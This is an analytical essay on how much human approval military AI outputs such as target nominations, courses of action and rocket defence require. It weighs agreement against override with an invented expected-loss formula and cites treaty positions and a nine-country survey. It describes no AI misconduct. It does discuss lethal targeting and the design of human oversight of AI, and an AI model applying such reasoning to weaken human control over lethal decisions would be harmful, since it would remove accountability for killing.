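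The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Unpredictable weapons are a worry because whoever switches one on may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch asks for a rule that a person must approve every strike.

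Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and regulates others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports Stop Killer Robots' more specific demand to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems.

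A treaty along these lines could still let a weapon attack radars inside a set area without anyone agreeing to each attack. It would also leave out most decision support, as the Geneva drafts do.

The ICRC's general principle is stricter than its treaty proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, after the November talks in Geneva, the ICRC said it had long urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". This principle comes close to requiring human agreement before every killing, but a commander who sets the target types and area in advance could claim not to have handed the decision over.

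### The case for agreeing to every use of force

Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that ground combat depends on judging what people intend, which software cannot do. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier uses context and behaviour to tell these apart, whereas a model compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos does not expect more data or computing power to close this gap.

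A rule without exceptions also has the practical advantage that a headquarters can't avoid it by reclassifying decisions. If only "critical" decisions need agreement, someone has to say which ones are critical, and a headquarters short of time will be tempted to shorten the list.

Ramos's own experience does not clearly support his conclusion. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. He authorised his men to engage, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The episode therefore supports having software check human decisions at least as much as having humans check the software. The human in this case added accountability, since Ramos immediately told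 his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

He also limits his claim. Autonomous weapons may work, he writes, at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter. (The Patriot shootdowns suggest that airspace can be less orderly than this.)

Another objection is that approval at the end comes too late. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a Breaking Defense essay by the same two National Defense University researchers as *Losing the Loop*, points out that algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time the software prompts a human to approve a strike. The human then chooses among the options that remain. Requiring approval for each of those earlier steps would give up the speed that makes the software attractive.

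### The case for relying on override

Hardly anyone argues that a power to override is enough for every AI output. The new US targeting doctrine comes closest, predicting that AI will initiate actions while humans monitor. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and to speed up operations.

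The argument from speed is that checks take time, and in an artillery duel the delay can kill one's own soldiers. An enemy may not accept the same delay. Scherrenburg warns in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, that adversaries may put operational advantage ahead of moral authority.

The other argument is that agreement is often a formality. An operator who sees only what the software sees has little to add, and if she must approve a hundred nominations one by one, she will stop reading them. If she didn't have to approve each one, she could concentrate on the few that look odd.

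This second argument is weaker than it seems, because an operator who clicks "agree" without looking would probably let a timer run out in the same way. Her empty agreement is a reason to give her more time, better information or fewer nominations, or to stop using the software, rather than to rely on her to notice mistakes unprompted. The speed argument is stronger, but only for outputs where a delay of seconds or minutes matters, which excludes much of a headquarters' work.

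### Varying the requirement with the decision

Scherrenburg would set the threshold for handing a decision to a machine according to the decision's impact at that moment. He would leave predictable, data-heavy work to AI, such as planning supply routes and watching borders, and keep strategic, ethical and crisis decisions with people. People would also always make the final decision on whether to use lethal force against enemy forces. He describes missile defence both as a system in which operators make the final launch decision and as one that can launch interceptors by itself, but he doesn't explain how to choose between them.

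In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano list five levels of autonomy and the kind of human engagement each requires. The last column of the table matches their levels with the designs compared here.

| Level | What the system does | Engagement required | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and recommends | Interpreting and validating outputs | Agreement |
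| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Questioning assumptions and the model's logic | Agreement |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Planned intervention points and enforced reviews | Override, with forced checks |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Built-in ethical limits and accountability | Upstream authorisation |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex settings | Testing before use and limits in doctrine | Upstream authorisation |

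This is more useful for someone who already has a system than for someone deciding what to build. It shows what people must do once the software has a certain amount of freedom, but not how much freedom it should have when nominating targets. Annett and Giordano partly fill that gap by calling for mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", but they leave the thresholds for others to define. They want deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. A fleeting target in a village combines high risk with little time, and they don't say which should take priority.

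Their definition of meaningful involvement is also loose enough that agreement, override or authorisation at an earlier stage could each satisfy it. It covers the ability to understand, allow, challenge "and/or" override outputs, either when the decision is made or through earlier design.

Their essay for Breaking Defense emphasises design more. They propose translating a commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software. They describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, $A(f)$, in which low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, $W(f)$, strengthens or weakens each part to produce the behaviour people see, $S(f)$.

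So far this is closer to a metaphor than a method. The essay gives no way to measure the frequencies, and it defines $S(f)$ inconsistently, as the system's realised behaviour in the text and as the supervisory constraints in a caption. The idea is sound, since somebody has to control the many outputs that nobody reviews. But, like any preset limit, encoded intent fails if the software has mislabelled the target.

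### Five questions about an output

A headquarters needs criteria for sorting its outputs. One is severity, or how bad the result would be if someone acted on a wrong output. Another is reversibility. A drone flying to the wrong valley can turn round, but a fired shell can't. Someone must also notice an error in time to reverse it, so a mistake that leaves no sign is irreversible in practice.

Sometimes the choice between requiring agreement and allowing only a power to stop depends on time alone. If the slowest reasonable check takes longer than the time left to act, requiring agreement amounts to forbidding the action in the hard cases.

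The error rate is useful only if staff know it for the conditions they are in. They can reasonably treat an unknown rate as high until someone has measured it.

The last question, which staff are most likely to skip, is whether the human reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as a report that a bridge collapsed last night. If she has none, her agreement puts her name in the log but adds no information to the decision. The headquarters should then get her that information or move the decision to someone who has it.

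### A rule for weighing the answers

The criteria often conflict, so a staff needs a way to weigh them. A simple one is to compare the expected losses for one output under each design.

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong. (In the earlier fires-cell arithmetic, $p$ was the share of correct nominations.) Reviewers whose agreement is required stop a share $c$ of the wrong outputs, and reviewers who can only override stop a share $v$. If acting on a wrong output does harm $H$, requiring agreement prevents an extra $p(c-v)H$ of expected harm per output.

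Reviewers also stop some outputs that are right, either by mistake or because they never get to them. Call these shares $r$ under agreement and $s$ under override, and let $B$ be the benefit lost each time. Agreement then costs an extra $(1-p)(r-s)B$, plus a cost $L$ for the added delay. Requiring agreement is worth it when

$$p(c-v)H > (1-p)(r-s)B + L$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers stop 60% of those under agreement but 20% under override. They also stop 10% of right outputs under agreement and 2% under override. A wrong action does 100 units of harm, a right one is worth 5, and the delay from requiring agreement loses 1. Compared with override, agreement prevents an average of $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 2$ units of harm per output. It loses $0.95 \times 0.08 \times 5 + 1 = 1.38$ units through stopped right actions and delay,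 so agreement is better. If a wrong action does 50 units of harm instead, agreement prevents only 1 unit and override is better. The two designs are equally good when a wrong action does 69 units of harm.

Small changes in the other numbers can also reverse the answer. With the harm back at 100, requiring agreement stops being worthwhile if the error rate falls below about 3.5%, or if reviewers who must agree stop fewer than about 48% of wrong outputs. A commander who halves the time for each review could therefore make the requirement no longer worthwhile without changing the rules. If reviewers do equally well under both designs, as they did in Reynolds's experiment, the left side is zero and requiring agreement only adds delay.

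In the earlier fires-cell example, if delay does no harm, the formula favours requiring agreement when a wrong strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed gun.

Both designs can also be worse than not using the software at all. With the invented numbers, each output under agreement brings a benefit of about 4.3, minus 1 for delay and 2 for the wrong actions that reviewers miss. If a wrong action did 200 units of harm, the missed errors would subtract 4 instead of 2, and the total would be negative. Agreement would still beat override, by 4 to 1.38, but the headquarters would do better to switch the system off. On these numbers, override is best when a wrong action does less than 69 units of harm, agreement is best from 69 to about 164, and using neither is best above that.

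### Five outputs from a land headquarters

| Output | If it is wrong | Time to check | What a person may know | Suggested design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply route | Usually a delay | Hours | The state of the road | Override |
| Sensor tasking | A gap in coverage | Seconds or minutes | Who is relying on the sensor | Override |
| Course of action | A lost battle, many deaths | Hours | The commander's intent, the state of the troops | Agreement |
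| Target nomination | Deaths that nobody can undo | Usually minutes | Raw video, local reports | Agreement, and a power to stop |
| Defence against rockets | A friendly aircraft shot down | Seconds | Little that helps in time | Override, within preset limits |

Software can send a supply convoy by a new route unless someone objects, because people usually have time to correct a bad route. But the staff could require an engineer to agree first if the route may cross an unsafe bridge or mined ground.

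Moving a drone or a radar's search area is usually easy to reverse, and a busy headquarters may do it hundreds of times a day, so even a small delay on each tasking adds up. The exceptions are sensors that are protecting troops in contact, flights across a border, and radars that would reveal their position by transmitting. The more serious problem is that a hundred reasonable taskings can together leave a village unwatched for a day, and nobody who looks at them one by one would notice. A daily map of the areas no sensor has covered would help more than requiring approval for each tasking.

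Requiring agreement on a course of action adds almost no time or work, because the staff has to write orders anyway and the commander's approval is already part of the procedure. The commander also knows things the software probably doesn't, such as how tired a battalion is or what an ally will accept. But approval won't help much if the software generated every option, because, as Annett and Giordano note of advisory systems, the way options are framed begins to shape perception before anyone deliberates. To reduce this effect, the staff could keep one option that people developed without the software.

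Target nominations should require human agreement because the harm is severe and irreversible, the error rates are substantial, and a person watching the video can often see what the model got wrong. The operator also needs a way to recall the order, in case an ambulance arrives after she agrees.

The hard case is an enemy battery that is shelling friendly troops. If the harm from delay in the invented example rises from 1 to 3, the right side becomes 3.38, which exceeds the 2 on the left, and override is the better choice. A commander might then authorise a short exception to the agreement requirement for guns that radar has tracked while firing, on ground that someone has just checked for civilians. The exception should expire automatically after an hour or so, because the check will soon be out of date. Alternatively, adding reviewers would shorten the delay and keep the agreement requirement.

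There is no such choice with rockets. Suppose reviewers could approve only one correct interception in ten before impact, and each rocket that gets through causes a loss of 50 units. Requiring agreement would then lose about 42 units of benefit per output and save fewer than 4, even if it stopped nearly all the wrong launches. Intercepting a rocket also does not conflict with Scherrenburg's rule about lethal effects, because nobody is aboard.

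As with Patriot, the main danger is to friendly aircraft, and someone has to protect them by setting limits beforehand on trajectories, areas and hours. When no rockets are expected and many friendly aircraft are flying, the crew should switch to requiring human agreement before firing.

### What the formula leaves out

The answer depends largely on the value of $H$, and the person who chooses it rarely bears the harm. An army that sets a low enough value for a wrong strike can use the formula to justify a 20-second review, like the one reported from Gaza, or no review at all. It could limit this by publishing the value or having someone outside the chain of command set it. The law of war also requires an army to carry out feasible checks, whatever the result of the calculation.

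The formula also treats outputs one at a time. In a real cell, each review delays the next, so the share of errors that reviewers stop depends on how many nominations are waiting. The formula leaves out the value of knowing afterwards who agreed to what.

The formula's most important omission is the moral claim that a person should make any decision to kill, whatever the error rates. Raising $H$ doesn't capture this claim, because it only gives mistakes more weight, and people who hold this view also object to correct strikes that nobody decided on. If software wrongly killed one person in a thousand strikes and human reviewers wrongly killed ten, the formula would favour the software, but these people would still object to using it without a human decision. The claim works better as a requirement, applied before any calculation, that no output leading to the killing of a person goes ahead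 without someone's agreement.

Ramos gives one reason for it when he writes that computers strip people of the features that distinguish them. On this view, a person about to be killed is owed a decision by someone who understands what killing is. The main reply is that that person, and certainly the farm workers beside the trailer, would prefer fewer mistakes. Armies already kill many people without considering them individually, for example when they shell a trench.

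The claim still holds against these replies if one is willing to accept the loss it entails, which the formula at least lets us calculate. In the invented example with a harm of 50, requiring agreement loses 0.38 units per output. Anyone who takes the claim seriously should also want reviewers to have time and information, and should be as dissatisfied with empty agreement as with a timer.

### What the public accepts

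For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The averages below give each country equal weight.

| Use of AI | Type | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
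|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommending evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
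| Suggesting attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

Support was lower for lethal uses in every country, and full autonomy mattered much more when the use was lethal. Going from a human in the loop to full autonomy lowered the average by about 0.06 for non-lethal uses and 0.42 for lethal ones. Every country rated the autonomous lethal system lowest, but only in Britain did it fall below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the middle as 3.5, which is wrong for a scale from 1 to 7.)

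These figures probably overstate support somewhat. The share of people who said they couldn't judge any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating. The item on autonomy also describes a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition on principle. Comparisons between countries are approximate because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

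The same survey found very strong agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with national averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in eight of the nine countries, the average rating for a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" was on the acceptable side of the scale. Respondents may make an exception for defence, or they may think it is enough control for a human to switch the system on or be able to switch it off.

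The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because none of its six uses involved a system that acts unless a person objects. It shows that people dislike removing humans from decisions about lethal force, but not whether they would accept a human who can only stop the system.
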